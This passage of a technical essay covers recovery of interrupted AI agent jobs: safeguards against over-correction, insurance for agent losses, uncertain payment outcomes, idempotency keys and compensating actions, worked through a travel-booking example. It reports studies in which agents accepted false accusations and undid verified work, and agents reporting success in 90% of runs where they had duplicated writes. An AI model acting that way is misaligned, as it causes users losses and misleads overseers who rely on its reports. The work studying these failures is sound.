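- The evidence rule instructs the agent to present new evidence that others can check before it undoes verified work.
- The confirmation gate is software that holds back a destructive call until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms a second time.
- The live-signal gate works the same way but switches on only when the recent transcript suggests that the agent has accepted a false accusation or overlooked the evidence.

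All the measures in this table run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Measure | Definition | No safeguard | Evidence rule | Confirmation gate | Live-signal gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-correction rate | Share of runs with any damage | 41.9 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| Realized harm | Average share of replayed events that fail | 34.4 | 11.4 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| False confession severity | How far the agent accepts the blame | 37.6 | 16.3 | 21.6 | 17.1 |
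| Evidence-recognition failure | How far the agent fails to use the supporting evidence | 23.9 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Caving despite counterevidence | Harm, weighted by how well the agent had used the evidence | 16.7 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Overall score | Average of confession severity, evidence failure and realized harm | 32.0 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 12.8 |

The evidence rule reduced the share of runs with damage by 69%, and the confirmation gate reduced it by 72%. The rule did more to stop agents accepting the blame, while the gate could block the damage even after an agent had accepted blame. A language model judged the confessions and the use of evidence. It agreed with experts on the confessions in 85.0% of the runs they checked, and on the use of evidence in 88.3%. The damage figures come from replaying events, so they don't depend on the model's judgment.

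Every accusation in the study was false, so an agent that never undid anything would have caused no damage. The results therefore don't show how often the safeguards would block a justified cancellation. In the client visit example, news that the client has postponed may be in a manager's inbox that the subagent can't read. The evidence rule would then block the right cancellation. A person could approve it through the confirmation gate, but not at 19:30 if nobody is on duty.

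The company can avoid this by making the decision before the run. The sales manager might approve this instruction: "If the hotel booking is still unsettled at 19:00, cancel it and keep the flight." The subagent then doesn't have to guess what the company wants or weigh an accusation, and ordinary software can check the time and the state of the booking. If the trip goes ahead, the company loses 60 euros and has to find another room. To fit OpenAI's rules, the subagent's scope would have to include this cancellation and its timer run until the hotel's deadline.

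### Who pays the cancellation fees

Even if someone with the right authority cancels in time, 260 euros are lost, or 340 if the visa service took its fee. The hotel and the airline will charge the company because they have no contract with the agent's developer. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying Trust* that users of most current agents pay for the service in advance and bear the remaining risk themselves.

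*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) surveys proposals for shifting such losses to others, including new liability rules, public funds and indemnities (a vendor's promises to cover a customer's losses). Some generative AI contracts already include indemnities. A company's existing insurance may explicitly cover an agent's mistakes, explicitly exclude them or not mention them. If the policy doesn't mention them, the company may not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

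Hua and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for handling payments when someone hires an agent. If the client visit used it, the process would be:

1. The company and the travel-agent service sign an agreement that defines the task, the deadlines and what counts as failure.
2. The company pays the service's fee into escrow, an account from which neither side can withdraw the money alone.
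3. An underwriter, which takes on risk for a price as an insurer does, quotes a premium. It may also require the service to deposit collateral, which the service can lose if it fails.
4. The company releases the money for the bookings.
5. An evaluator checks the result. The service receives its fee if it succeeded, and otherwise the company gets the fee back.
6. If the failure is covered, the company can claim its loss up to an agreed limit.

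If the company refuses to pay the premium or the service refuses to deposit collateral, the job ends unless a person accepts the full risk in writing. Before the booking money is transferred, then, everyone knows who will bear any loss.

Suppose the service charges 20 euros and deposits 100 euros as collateral. The orchestrator crashes, someone cancels the hotel and the flight, and it turns out the visa service never took the money. If the agreement counts the crash as a covered failure, the company gets back its 20-euro fee and recovers its 260-euro loss, 100 euros from the collateral and 160 from the underwriter. But the parties can't tell whether the claim is for 260 or 340 euros until somebody finds out whether the visa payment went through.

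Under the standard, if a job ends before the company releases the booking money, the system returns the collateral and may refund the premium. After the money is released, the system can only compensate the company for its loss. It doesn't cancel the booking, so someone else still has to run the compensating actions. Hua and colleagues also limit the standard to financial losses, so it wouldn't help a client who has moved a board meeting to fit the flight.

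The right to cancel affects the price of this protection. In a simulation of the standard, Hua and colleagues calculate the premium as

premium = p × (1 − s) × M × (1 + k)

where p is the estimated chance of a covered failure, M is the money at risk, s is the share of M covered by collateral, and k is the underwriter's margin for costs and profit. Their simulation assumes that a failure loses the whole sum the user handed over. For the client visit this would be 1,820 euros, the price of all five steps. With a 2% chance of failure, 25% collateral and a 20% margin, the premium would be about 33 euros.

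But most of that money is recoverable if someone can cancel in time. With a dependable recoverer, the loss is at most 340 euros, and the same formula gives a premium of about 6 euros. If nobody can cancel the hotel by 20:00, the loss may reach 880 euros and the premium about 16. These prices are only illustrative. Hua and colleagues tested the mechanism on 5,000 simulated jobs and did not calibrate the failure rates to real agents.

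Insurance could also make the company less careful about cancelling on time, so the agreement should specify who must cancel and by when. Suppose the company's administrator revokes every credential at 14:00, so nobody can cancel the hotel that evening. The underwriter may refuse to pay the extra 540 euros because the company's decision caused them, while the company may blame the crash. To settle the dispute, they would need a record of who had the right to cancel, who tried to, and when the hotel refused.

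## Finding out what happened, then choosing to finish, undo or wait

At 15:00 the travel coordinator has claimed job 417 and has permission to cancel the job's bookings. It first has to find out, as far as it can, whether the visa service took the 80 euros. Then someone has to decide whether the trip goes ahead.

### What happened and what the caller saw

Trofimov and Novikov analyse such situations with an effect history, which lists events in the outside world separately from what the calling software observed. Each try at an operation counts as an attempt, so two requests to pay the visa fee are two attempts at one operation. The software observes each attempt as "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". It ends a job by either aborting it or committing it, and committing asserts that every required operation took effect.

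For the visa fee, three histories are possible.

| Entry | Request lost | Payment made, reply lost | Still processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to pay the fee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The service takes 80 euros | No | Yes | Not yet |
| The caller's observation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The histories differ only in the middle row, which the coordinator can't see. The payment has a definite state at the visa service, and "unknown" means only that the coordinator doesn't know what that state is.

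Trofimov and Novikov describe three anomalies that can follow when software acts anyway:

- Duplicated effect (A1): the software sends the payment again, both requests succeed, and the company pays 160 euros.
- Missing committed effect (A2): the software assumes that the payment succeeded, reserves the car, emails the client and closes the job. If the request got lost, the traveller has no visa.
- Orphaned compensation (A3): the software sends a refund or cancellation without knowing whether there is anything to reverse, such as a refund for a charge that may have failed. The name has nothing to do with orphaned subagents.

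Their other five anomalies can occur even when the software knows every outcome.

### Why guessing can't be made safe

Suppose the visa service has no way to look up a payment and no protection against repeats. The coordinator can't tell which of the three histories occurred, so its choice can't depend on that. Repeating the payment, assuming it went through, and requesting a refund are each wrong in at least one history, and abandoning the job without reversing anything may leave a charge in place.

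Waiting avoids all four mistakes but leaves the job open. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that without an authoritative way to settle the outcome, no protocol can both close the job and guarantee that it is safe. They present this as a consequence of their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* contains a proof for a related case, in which the caller can look up payments but the original request may still be on its way. Suppose a recovery program always completes the payment within time T if the original request was lost. It must then send the payment again before T. Suppose also that the original was only delayed and takes effect after T + λ, where λ is the time a new payment needs to show up in the lookup. Until T, the program has the same information as it would if the request had been lost, so it sends the payment again, and the original goes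 through afterwards too.

Any waiting time the developers choose will fail if the request is delayed for longer. The proof assumes that the service doesn't accept idempotency keys and that nobody knows an upper limit on the delay. If the visa service guaranteed that it would discard requests older than ten minutes, the coordinator could wait ten minutes plus λ and then trust the lookup.

### Requests that never left

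The company can settle some doubtful cases from its own record, without asking the provider. When *Agent libOS* restarts after a crash, it sorts interrupted operations into three categories.

| What the record contains | Conclusion | What the recovery code does |
|---|---|---|
| No intention | The request never left | Nothing |
| An intention, and proof that sending had not begun | The request never left | Drops the intention and gives back the permission and budget reserved for it |
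| An intention, and sending may have begun | Unknown | Doesn't resend, and treats any one-time permission as used |

Under these rules, a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process never counts as evidence that nothing happened. Only evidence from the provider, such as a receipt, can settle whether the action went through, and the developers must have written code to fetch it. Until that evidence arrives, the system can flag the job as needing attention. It also assumes the highest possible cost where it has no better measurement. The travel coordinator could likewise count the 80 euros as spent when it checks what remains of the sales manager's 2,000-euro limit.

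*Agent libOS* reports crashing its system at six points in this procedure, using a test provider that kept its own ledger. In all six tests, no restart led to a second request, and unknown work stayed flagged. But the system doesn't compensate for anything. It puts safety ahead of closing the job, as the argument above requires, so an operation with no way to fetch a receipt can stay flagged indefinitely.

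### Asking the provider

Trofimov and Novikov list several ways to settle the outcome of a request that may have been sent. A recoverer should start with a status query, because it changes nothing and leaves the company free to finish or undo the job. If the service has no status query, the company has to decide first whether the trip is going ahead. If so, it can repeat the payment with the original idempotency key; otherwise, it can use a cancellation that itself checks whether the original payment took effect.

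A status query has to distinguish a payment that is still pending from one that failed and can't succeed later. "Not found" could mean either, or that the lookup is out of date. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that checking before retrying still prevents many duplicates. The benefit depends on what the lookup can detect. In the simulations in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, six leading models duplicated a write in only 0.5% of runs when the action had taken effect but the reply was lost, and in 56% when the request was still under way.

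Waiting before the check helps if the wait is long enough. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of jobs right. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour got only 84% right. The agents themselves rarely waited sensibly. In all 123 runs where an agent waited at least a minute before repeating a delayed write, it still produced a duplicate. Most of these agents had allowed for the lookup's lag but not for the time the request itself might take.

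A lookup that misses pending requests can be worse than none. The leading models duplicated 13% of writes to a service without a lookup, compared with 28% to 31% of unprotected writes to services that had one. Without a lookup, they usually referred the problem to a human operator. One safety program's notice that it would check before any repeat discouraged such referrals. With the program running, GPT-6 Sol's referrals fell from 12% to 3% of delayed requests, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

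The agents' own reports were no help, because the agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. So even if the subagent reports that it paid the visa fee, the coordinator should check with the visa service.

### Repeating the request with the same key

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a rule for when a repeat is justified. Let a be the proposed repeat and W the set of situations that fit the evidence. In simplified notation:

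Justified(a) = Protected(a), or for every w in W: Ended(w) and NoEffect(w)

Repeating a request is justified only if an idempotency key makes the repeat harmless or the evidence rules out every situation in which the original request has taken effect or still might. If no situation fits the evidence, something is wrong with the evidence, and it doesn't justify a repeat. A repeat that meets neither condition is unjustified even if it succeeds.

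Liu and colleagues worked out what each possible reaction leads to. For the visa fee, the results are:

| Reaction | Request lost | Payment made, reply lost | Still processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with the original key | One payment | One payment | One payment |
| Repeat with a different key | One payment | Two payments | Two payments |
| Wait | No payment, job open | One payment, job open | One payment, job open |
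| Treat the fee as paid | No payment, job wrongly closed | One payment | One payment |

Only repeating the request with its original key gives the right result in every column. This works only if the content of the request is identical and the key has not expired. With a 24-hour limit, the coordinator has until early tomorrow afternoon. If the subagent sent the first request without a key, adding one now doesn't help, because the service can't match the new request to the original.

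A language model may also pick the wrong key. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna that a request had timed out and gave it the original key, it used that key in all 40 decisions. When the prompt also listed an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", it used the original key in only 10 of 40. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", it used the original in 39 of 40. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The tests covered only four simulated software tasks. A coordinator can avoid the problem by having ordinary code copy the key from the record.

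### When a restarted model rewords its request

The danger is greater if the recoverer is a model restored from a checkpoint, because the original key may be missing from its context, as in the duplicate bank transfers that Zheng and colleagues produced. Even if developers set the model to always choose its most likely output, small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

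Zheng and colleagues propose a program called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that reflect intent, such as the amount and the recipient. If the new call meant the same as an old one, ACRFence would return the recorded response instead of sending the call again. If it meant something different, ACRFence would block it until the agent explicitly started a new branch of work.

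ACRFence's designers have not yet built it, and they acknowledge that the model that compares calls could misjudge one or be deliberately deceived. ACRFence also needs a recorded response, and the visa fee has none. It might stop a second payment, but somebody would still have to find out what happened to the first.

Restored agents may also hold permissions they have already used. In another test, an agent used a single-use approval to delete one customer's data and was then restored to a checkpoint from before the deletion. A simulated service that checked only the approval's digital signature accepted it again for a different customer in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected it. A replacement orchestrator that starts from a checkpoint should therefore check both its bookings and its approvals against the shared record.

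### Cancelling something that may not exist

If the company already knows it doesn't want the result, it can send a cancellation that works whether or not the original request succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov don't count this as an orphaned compensation, because the provider checks whether the original request took effect and reverses it only if it did.

*Beyond the saga pattern* (Friedrichsen, 2024) explains that sagas running across separate services depend on such cancellations. If a coordinator restarts and finds a step that began but has no recorded end, and the step isn't safe to repeat, it has to roll the saga back. It then sends a compensation for a step that may never have run, or may still run later. The step's original request and its compensation therefore have to commute, meaning they lead to the same result in whichever order they arrive.

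Hotel bookings don't automatically have this property. Suppose the subagent's request for a room gets stuck in a network queue. The coordinator sends a cancellation, the hotel finds no reservation, and the coordinator closes the job. A minute later the delayed request arrives and the hotel reserves the room. Nobody will cancel that reservation, because the booking is already recorded as cancelled.

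Seata, a transaction system from Alibaba for services that reserve first and confirm later, calls this problem "hanging". Since version 1.5.1 it has offered a fix, which developers have to switch on:

1. A cancellation arrives, and the service looks for a record of the reservation under the job's and the step's identifiers.
2. If it finds none, it cancels nothing but saves a marker under those identifiers.
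3. When the late reservation arrives, the service first tries to save a record under the same identifiers. The database allows only one, so the service rejects the reservation.

Seata saves each record in the same local transaction as the change it belongs to, so a crash can't leave one without the other. But the service that takes the reservation has to run this code, so the company can't add the marker from outside. The service also has to keep the marker for longer than a request can be delayed.

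If the hotel accepts idempotency keys, the coordinator can get a similar result by repeating the booking with the original key and then canceling it. A late copy of the original request carries the same key, so it won't create another reservation while the hotel still stores the key. The company may pay the 60-euro cancellation fee for a room the original request had not reserved, but it avoids a possible 600-euro charge.

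### If the provider offers none of these

A person can still phone the visa service. If that fails too, the company has to risk one of the anomalies, and it can choose the cheaper one. Suppose the trip is going ahead, is worth 2,000 euros and is impossible without the visa. Let r be the probability that the service has taken the fee. Paying again costs 80 euros. Not paying again risks the 2,000 euros with probability 1 − r. Paying again is better if

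80 < 2,000 × (1 − r)

which is true whenever r is below 0.96. The company may well pay twice, and the repeat is unjustified under the rule in *RetryBench*, which doesn't weigh costs. But a duplicate costs little here compared with a traveller stopped at the border. With a 50,000-euro transfer in place of the visa fee, the company should leave the job open until someone can find out what happened.

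### Whether to finish or undo

Suppose the visa service does have a status query, and at 15:05 it shows that the service charged the 80 euros. The company has spent this non-refundable fee whether or not the trip goes ahead, so the fee doesn't affect the comparison.

Undoing the rest costs 260 euros, with 60 lost on the hotel and 200 on the flight. Finishing costs 1,740 euros, made up of 600 for the hotel, 900 for the flight and 240 for the car. The comparison includes the hotel and flight prices, even though the subagent has already booked both, because the company can still get most of that money back.

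Assume that the trip is worth 2,000 euros to the company if it is still wanted and nothing if it isn't, and let p be the probability that it is wanted. Finishing is better than undoing if

2,000p − 1,740 > −260

which gives p > 1,480/2,000 = 0.74. The 1,480 euros are the price of the car plus the 1,240 euros in refunds that the company gives up by finishing.

The threshold depends heavily on what the trip is worth. If the trip could win a contract and were worth 5,000 euros, finishing would be better whenever p was above about 0.30. The visa fee matters much less. If the service had not charged it, finishing would cost another 80 euros, which would raise the threshold from 0.74 to 0.78. Unless p is between those two values, a coordinator that can't tell whether the fee was charged can still choose between finishing and undoing, and it needs to find out only when it is about to finish.

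### What it is worth to ask first

The hotel will accept a cancellation for 60 euros until 20:00, so the coordinator doesn't have to choose at 15:05 and can first ask the sales manager whether the meeting is still on.

| Choice | Result if the trip is wanted | Result if it isn't | Expected value | At p = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo now | −260 | −260 | −260 | −260 |
| Finish now | +260 | −1,740 | 2,000p − 1,740 | −260 |
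| Ask, then act on the answer | +260 | −260 | 520p − 260 | +124.80 |

At the threshold, asking is worth 384.80 euros more than either immediate choice. This assumes that a correct answer arrives in time to act before 20:00, that asking costs nothing, and that prices and availability don't change meanwhile. It also assumes that the company won't later rebook a trip it has undone or cancel one it has finished.

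Suppose instead that asking costs 20 euros of people's time. Before subtracting that cost, asking gains 520p euros over undoing immediately and 1,480 × (1 − p) euros over finishing immediately. Undoing without asking is therefore better only if p is below about 0.04, and finishing without asking is better only if p is above about 0.986. A coordinator will rarely have a reliable estimate of p, but with these costs a rough guess is enough, because asking is best for almost every value of p. The coordinator might base its guess on earlier jobs that stopped the same way, or on the reason for the stop if someone recorded one.

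Prices can also rise during the wait. If the hire car became 100 euros more expensive, the expected value of asking at p = 0.74 would fall from 124.80 to 50.80 euros. The coordinator can avoid the increase by reserving the car at 15:05, if it has permission to book and the reservation can still be cancelled for free. It should hold back the email, since the client may act on it.

This fits older advice on distributed systems. Friedrichsen quotes a 2009 paper by Pat Helland and Dave Campbell, who recommend first sending violations of business rules to a person. If that is too expensive, they recommend writing software that reduces the chance of needing a person. A 1,740-euro trip is worth asking someone about, but for thousands of interrupted two-euro orders, the company would do better to set a rule in advance.

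### When nobody answers

At 19:00 the travel desk has closed and the sales manager hasn't replied. The coordinator can treat the two bookings separately, because the hotel's deadline is an hour away while the airline's refund is available until 09:00 on 9 December. Suppose someone will answer before then and the company could book a similar room again for 600 euros.

| Choice at 19:00 | Result if the trip is wanted | Result if it isn't | Expected value at p = 0.74 |
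|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the hotel and the flight | −260 | −260 | −260 |
| Cancel the hotel, keep the flight | +200 | −260 | +80.40 |
| Keep both | +260 | −800 | −15.60 |

Cancelling only the hotel is best here. It costs the company an extra 60 euros if the trip is wanted and saves 540 if it isn't, so keeping the room would be better only if p were above 0.9. The instruction the sales manager might approve in advance, to cancel the hotel at 19:00 and keep the flight, is therefore sensible at these prices.

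It would be a bad instruction in a city where rooms are scarce. If a replacement cost 300 euros more, the company would lose 360 euros by cancelling a room it turned out to need, and keeping the room would be better at any p above 0.6. The coordinator should look up current room prices before it cancels, and the instruction could set a limit, such as "unless a similar room now costs more than 700 euros".

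If there is still no answer shortly before 09:00 on 9 December, the coordinator must again choose between finishing and undoing. It would now have to rebook the hotel, so finishing would cost another 1,740 euros, compared with 200 for cancelling the flight. Finishing is better only if p is above 0.77. A person should have set a default for this case too by then, because a program shouldn't commit the company to a trip based on its own estimate.

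### What the pivot changes

The visa payment was the saga's pivot, and in the standard scheme a saga that has passed its pivot has to finish. That rule protects the all-or-nothing guarantee, since the company can no longer undo the job without losing money. But finishing may not be worth the money either. If the client has cancelled the meeting, the company should accept the loss of the visa fee and cancel the rest.

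Finishing may also be impossible, because in this run the car comes after the pivot and there may be none left. The coordinator should make sure it can get a car before it commits to finishing. If it can't, a replacement orchestrator or a person can look for a train. If there is no train either, the only option is to undo the work.

Suppose the itinerary email had already gone out. Cancelling the hotel and the flight would still cost the company 260 euros, but the client might have moved other appointments to fit the visit. The calculation above doesn't include the client's losses, so the coordinator should ask someone before abandoning the trip on that basis.

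### The order of decisions

For an interrupted job in general, the recoverer can work in this order:

1. Find the next deadline and subtract the time needed to act. For the client visit, the hotel's deadline is 20:00 and the coordinator plans to act by 19:00. It should ask well before 18:00, while the travel desk is open.
2. Settle what it can about unknown outcomes from the record and from status queries. It should not repeat or cancel a doubtful step yet, because either could commit the company to one side of the decision.
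3. Check whether someone has already decided. If a manager stopped the job because the meeting was off, the recoverer can start undoing it within its permissions. If a standing instruction says to finish all jobs of this kind after a crash, it can go ahead.
4. Check whether the job has passed its pivot, whether outsiders have already acted on it, and whether the missing steps can still succeed. If an essential step can't succeed and has no substitute, the recoverer should undo what it can.
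5. If finishing and undoing are both still possible, ask someone who is entitled to decide. Meanwhile, it can take any permitted step that is free to reverse and keeps an option open, such as reserving the car.
6. If nobody answers in time, act only on the item whose deadline is about to pass, and only as an approved default allows. Without one, leave the item alone and alert a person again.
7. Return to step 1 for the next deadline.

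The question in step 5 should include the default, so the reader knows what will happen if they don't answer. For job 417, the coordinator could write to the sales manager: "The booking job for the client visit stopped at 14:00. Is the meeting on 10 December still on? If you don't answer by 19:00, we will cancel the hotel for 60 euros and keep the flight, which is refundable at the same price until 09:00 on 9 December."

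## Carrying out the compensating actions

At 16:00 the sales manager replies that the client has called off the meeting, so the coordinator has to undo job 417. The hotel and flight are still booked, and the visa service has taken its fee. The subagent never booked the hire car or sent the email. Suppose that the visa application quotes the flight number and that the applicant can withdraw it, but without a refund. The subagent also added a row with the traveller's name and dates to the shared travel spreadsheet.

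### The procedure

1. Record the decision to undo the job, and stop every agent still working on it.
2. List the steps in the log that took effect or may have done, and settle unknown outcomes as far as possible.
3. Build a dependency graph by drawing an arrow from each step to every earlier step whose result it used.
4. Pick a step that no remaining step depends on. If there are several, start with the one whose deadline comes first.
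5. Record the intention to compensate for it, send the request, and record the provider's answer.
6. If the compensation fails, retry it, try an alternative or pass it to a person. Until it succeeds, leave alone whatever this step depends on, but carry on with the rest.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until there is nothing left that the recoverer can undo, then report to the user.

Steps 3 to 5 resemble the rollback procedure that Perera and colleagues automate, which rebuilds the graph from a log of tool calls. Step 6 differs because their procedure stops and reports an error at the first compensation that fails. If the coordinator tried the flight first and the airline's system was down, it would never reach the hotel, and the charge would rise to 600 euros at 20:00. Their procedure also treats a tool as having no side effects if no compensation for it can be found. A recoverer should list such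 a step as residue instead, or the 80-euro visa fee will be missing from the accounts.

In the client visit, the visa application depends on the flight, and the hotel depends on neither. The coordinator can therefore cancel the hotel and withdraw the application at the same time, but it should withdraw the application before it cancels the flight. If it cancelled the flight first, the visa service might look up the flight, find no booking and refuse the application, and the traveller might have to declare that refusal on their next application.

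### Reverse order and parallel work

When an agent takes its steps one at a time, each step can only have used the results of earlier ones. Undoing them in strict reverse order therefore respects every dependency, and it is the right choice if nobody recorded what depended on what. But reverse order would leave the hotel until last. That does no harm at 16:00, but at 19:55 the coordinator would use its last five minutes to cancel a flight that stays refundable until 9 December. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* doesn't require reverse order and allows some steps to run in parallel. It suggests starting with the data that inconsistency would harm most.

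When a job has several subagents, the coordinator also needs a rule for the order in which to undo their work. "Sagas" (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a system that undoes each process's steps in reverse order. If one process started another, the system undoes all the child's steps before any steps the parent took before starting it. The rule sets no order between processes that ran in parallel, even if one read the other's data. Suppose one subagent books a hotel while another reads the address and orders a taxi there. The rule lets the coordinator cancel the hotel first. If the taxi cancellation then fails, the company still has a taxi going to a hotel where it no longer has a booking.

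Newer designs are stricter about when a step can be undone. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a system that checks changes to AI-generated workflows before accepting them. It refuses a compensation that would undo a step while another step that depends on it remains in force. The recovery model in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* also refuses to undo a step while a dependent step is pending. Under that rule, a visa payment still in progress would delay cancelling the flight but not the hotel.

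The stricter rule is the better default for agents, which often act on whatever they have read. However, if the visa payment were still pending just before 09:00 on 9 December, waiting any longer would cost the company the 700-euro refund. And if the itinerary email had already gone out, the company could never cancel the flight under a literal reading of the rule, since nobody can unsend the email. In Chang and Geng's system, a step stops being in force once another supersedes it, so a correction to the client could reasonably count as superseding the email. A person should decide on any other exception.

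### A second crash

The coordinator may crash too. Suppose it stops between the two cancellations.

| Time | What happens | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | The coordinator records its decision | Job 417: undoing |
| 16:11 | It sends the hotel cancellation | Hotel: cancelling |
| 16:12 | The hotel confirms and keeps 60 euros | Hotel: cancelled |
| 16:13 | The visa service confirms the withdrawal | Visa application: withdrawn |
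| 16:14 | The coordinator crashes | Flight: still booked |
| 16:20 | It restarts and reads the record | Job 417: undoing, flight still booked |
| 16:21 | It sends the flight cancellation | Flight: cancelling |
| 16:22 | The airline confirms and keeps 200 euros | Flight: cancelled, refund due |

Without the 16:10 entry, the restarted coordinator would find a trip with a flight but no hotel, and might try to complete it by booking another room.

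A crash is harder to handle if it happens after the airline has cancelled the flight but before the coordinator has recorded the confirmation. The record then shows only "cancelling", so the cancellation has an unknown outcome, as the visa payment did earlier. The coordinator can look up booking K7QX2M or send the cancellation again.

### Why compensating actions must be safe to repeat

Resending the cancellation request is harmless if it names the booking, because the airline will find that it has already cancelled K7QX2M. Other compensating actions are riskier to repeat. A program that refunds a customer 80 euros may pay 160 if it runs twice, and one that subtracts one from the number of reserved seats may free two. Developers can prevent this by giving each refund its own stored idempotency key, and by cancelling a named reservation instead of changing a total.

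Databases have a more general protection against undoing the same change twice. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) points to ARIES, a recovery method that logs each undo action so that a crash can't make the database repeat it. This works because the database controls both the log and the data, but the company doesn't control the airline's system.

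Korth and colleagues also require a compensation to finish once it has started. After a crash, the system resumes it instead of reversing it. Suppose the sales manager writes at 16:11 that the meeting is back on. The hotel cancellation is already in progress, and trying to withdraw it would add another request with an uncertain outcome. The coordinator should let it finish, keep the flight, whose cancellation hasn't started, and book a room as a new step.

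### When a compensation fails

Garcia-Molina and Salem first assume that compensating programs contain no errors, then drop the assumption later in the paper. If a compensating program tries to read a file that doesn't exist, it will probably fail the same way every time. The saga is then stuck, because the system can neither complete the compensation nor abandon it. A saga that only goes forward can also get stuck if one of its remaining steps contains a bug.

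Garcia-Molina and Salem offer two remedies for a compensating action that fails because of a bug. One is the recovery block, a technique from fault-tolerant software in which a second piece of code pursues the same goal by a different method. If the first version fails, the system restores the state from before the attempt and runs the second. Programmers can supply such alternates for compensations as well as for ordinary steps. The other remedy is for a programmer to make the repair manually. Garcia-Molina and Salem compare this with running the whole job as one long transaction, where an error would throw away all the work and somebody would still have to fix the bug.

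For an agent's bookings, the recoverer can go through three stages:

- **Retry.** This suits temporary faults such as an overloaded server. If the hotel replies that the account has no right to cancel, another attempt will get the same answer, so the problem should go straight to a person.
- **Use an alternative.** If the booking website is down, the coordinator can email the hotel. It can't reset the hotel's system first, as a database would before running a recovery block, so it should check whether the first request worked. Two cancellations of one room do no harm, but two refund requests by different routes may both succeed.
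- **Ask a person.** In an example design from Microsoft, a request that keeps failing moves to a separate queue, and the system sends an alert with the reason and the identifiers of the job.

The alert has to arrive while somebody can still act on it. The travel desk closes at 18:00 and needs an hour to respond, so the coordinator should give up on the first two stages by 17:00.

### A test of correct compensation

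Even a compensation that runs without errors may damage other people's work. Korth and colleagues give an exact test. Let T be the transaction to undo, C its compensation, and D the other transactions that used data T had changed. Let S be the state of the database at the start. X is the history of everything that ran, including T, D and C, and Y is a possible history of D alone. The compensation is sound if there is a Y for which

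X(S) = Y(S)

In other words, the database must end in a state that the other work could have produced if T had never run.

In one of their examples, two transactions each add a record to a table and enter its key on the same page of the table's index. Undoing the first transaction by restoring the old page would also remove the second's key. Deleting only the first transaction's key passes the test, because it leaves the index as it would have been if only the second transaction had run.

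It passes because the operations commute. Deleting one key and inserting a different one give the same result in either order, so the deletion has the same effect as if it had come directly after the insertion it cancels. Korth and colleagues prove that a compensation is sound whenever all its operations commute with all the operations of the dependent transactions.

A compensating action can fail to undo all the effects of the original transaction. Suppose a flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are reserved, and the airline has already rejected 10 requests. Transaction T reserves the last five seats, so the airline turns down another customer who asks for three. The compensating transaction C then cancels T's reservation, which frees the five seats but leaves the airline with 11 rejected requests instead of 10.

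| | Seats reserved | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 10 |
| After T, the rejection and C | 95 | 11 |
| If T had never run | 98 | 10 |

The second customer's request checks for free seats, and the result depends on whether that check runs before or after the cancellation. Cancelling T's seats doesn't reverse the rejection. The airline could offer the freed seats to people on a waiting list, and Korth and colleagues allow a compensation to include this extra work. But by then the customer may have bought a ticket elsewhere.

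They still regard the result as acceptable and define weaker tests for such cases. For example, a system might require only that a compensation never leaves more seats reserved than the aircraft has. They leave out actions that can't be reversed, such as dispensing cash. The full test is most useful for files and databases that the company controls. The company can't apply the test to the hotel, because it doesn't know whether anyone asked for the room between the booking and 16:12.

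### Experiments with files, Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether undoing an agent's change preserves other people's later work. Their first experiment tried three recovery methods on four small text files in four situations, for 48 observations. The first method restored a copy saved before the agent's edit, and the second did so only if nobody had changed the file since. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from later ones.

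| After the agent's edit | Saved copy | Saved copy, if unchanged since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps their work |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

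The results were the same for all four files. In the fourth situation, the software couldn't save a copy before the agent's edit, so it blocked the edit. Leaving a file alone protects the later work but doesn't complete the recovery, so a person still has to reconcile the two edits.

The second experiment covered Git, which keeps the version history of files, and SQLite, a small database. Waghmare and Sufi ran six tools through 16 scenarios, each with two sets of text, for a total of 32 observations. A complete repeat produced the same results.

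A Git commit is a saved version of the files, and a soft reset moves a branch back to an earlier commit without changing the files. The reset fully undid an ordinary commit by the agent, as far as the experiment measured, but not one the agent made while a merge of two branches was pending. In that case, the branch, the files and the list of changes ready to commit returned to their earlier state, but the markers of a merge in progress did not, so the next commit would have no link to the second branch. The registry had labelled the commit tool R1, or exactly restorable, and this exception shows that the label needs a condition.

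A worse error occurred when a colleague had committed after the agent. An instruction to go back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. When the recovery program first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest, it left both commits in place. A coordinator could make the same mistake by cancelling the traveller's most recent booking instead of the one with reference K7QX2M.

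In one SQLite scenario, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the recovery program deleted the table. This destroyed the row but returned the database to its original state, so a check against that state would have passed. No compensation could pass Korth and colleagues' test here, because the row could not have been added without the agent's table. A more careful version of the recovery program detected the row and left the table in place.

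Changed values were easier to undo. The recovery program restored the old value only if the row hadn't changed since the agent's update; otherwise, it changed nothing. It kept later edits to other rows.

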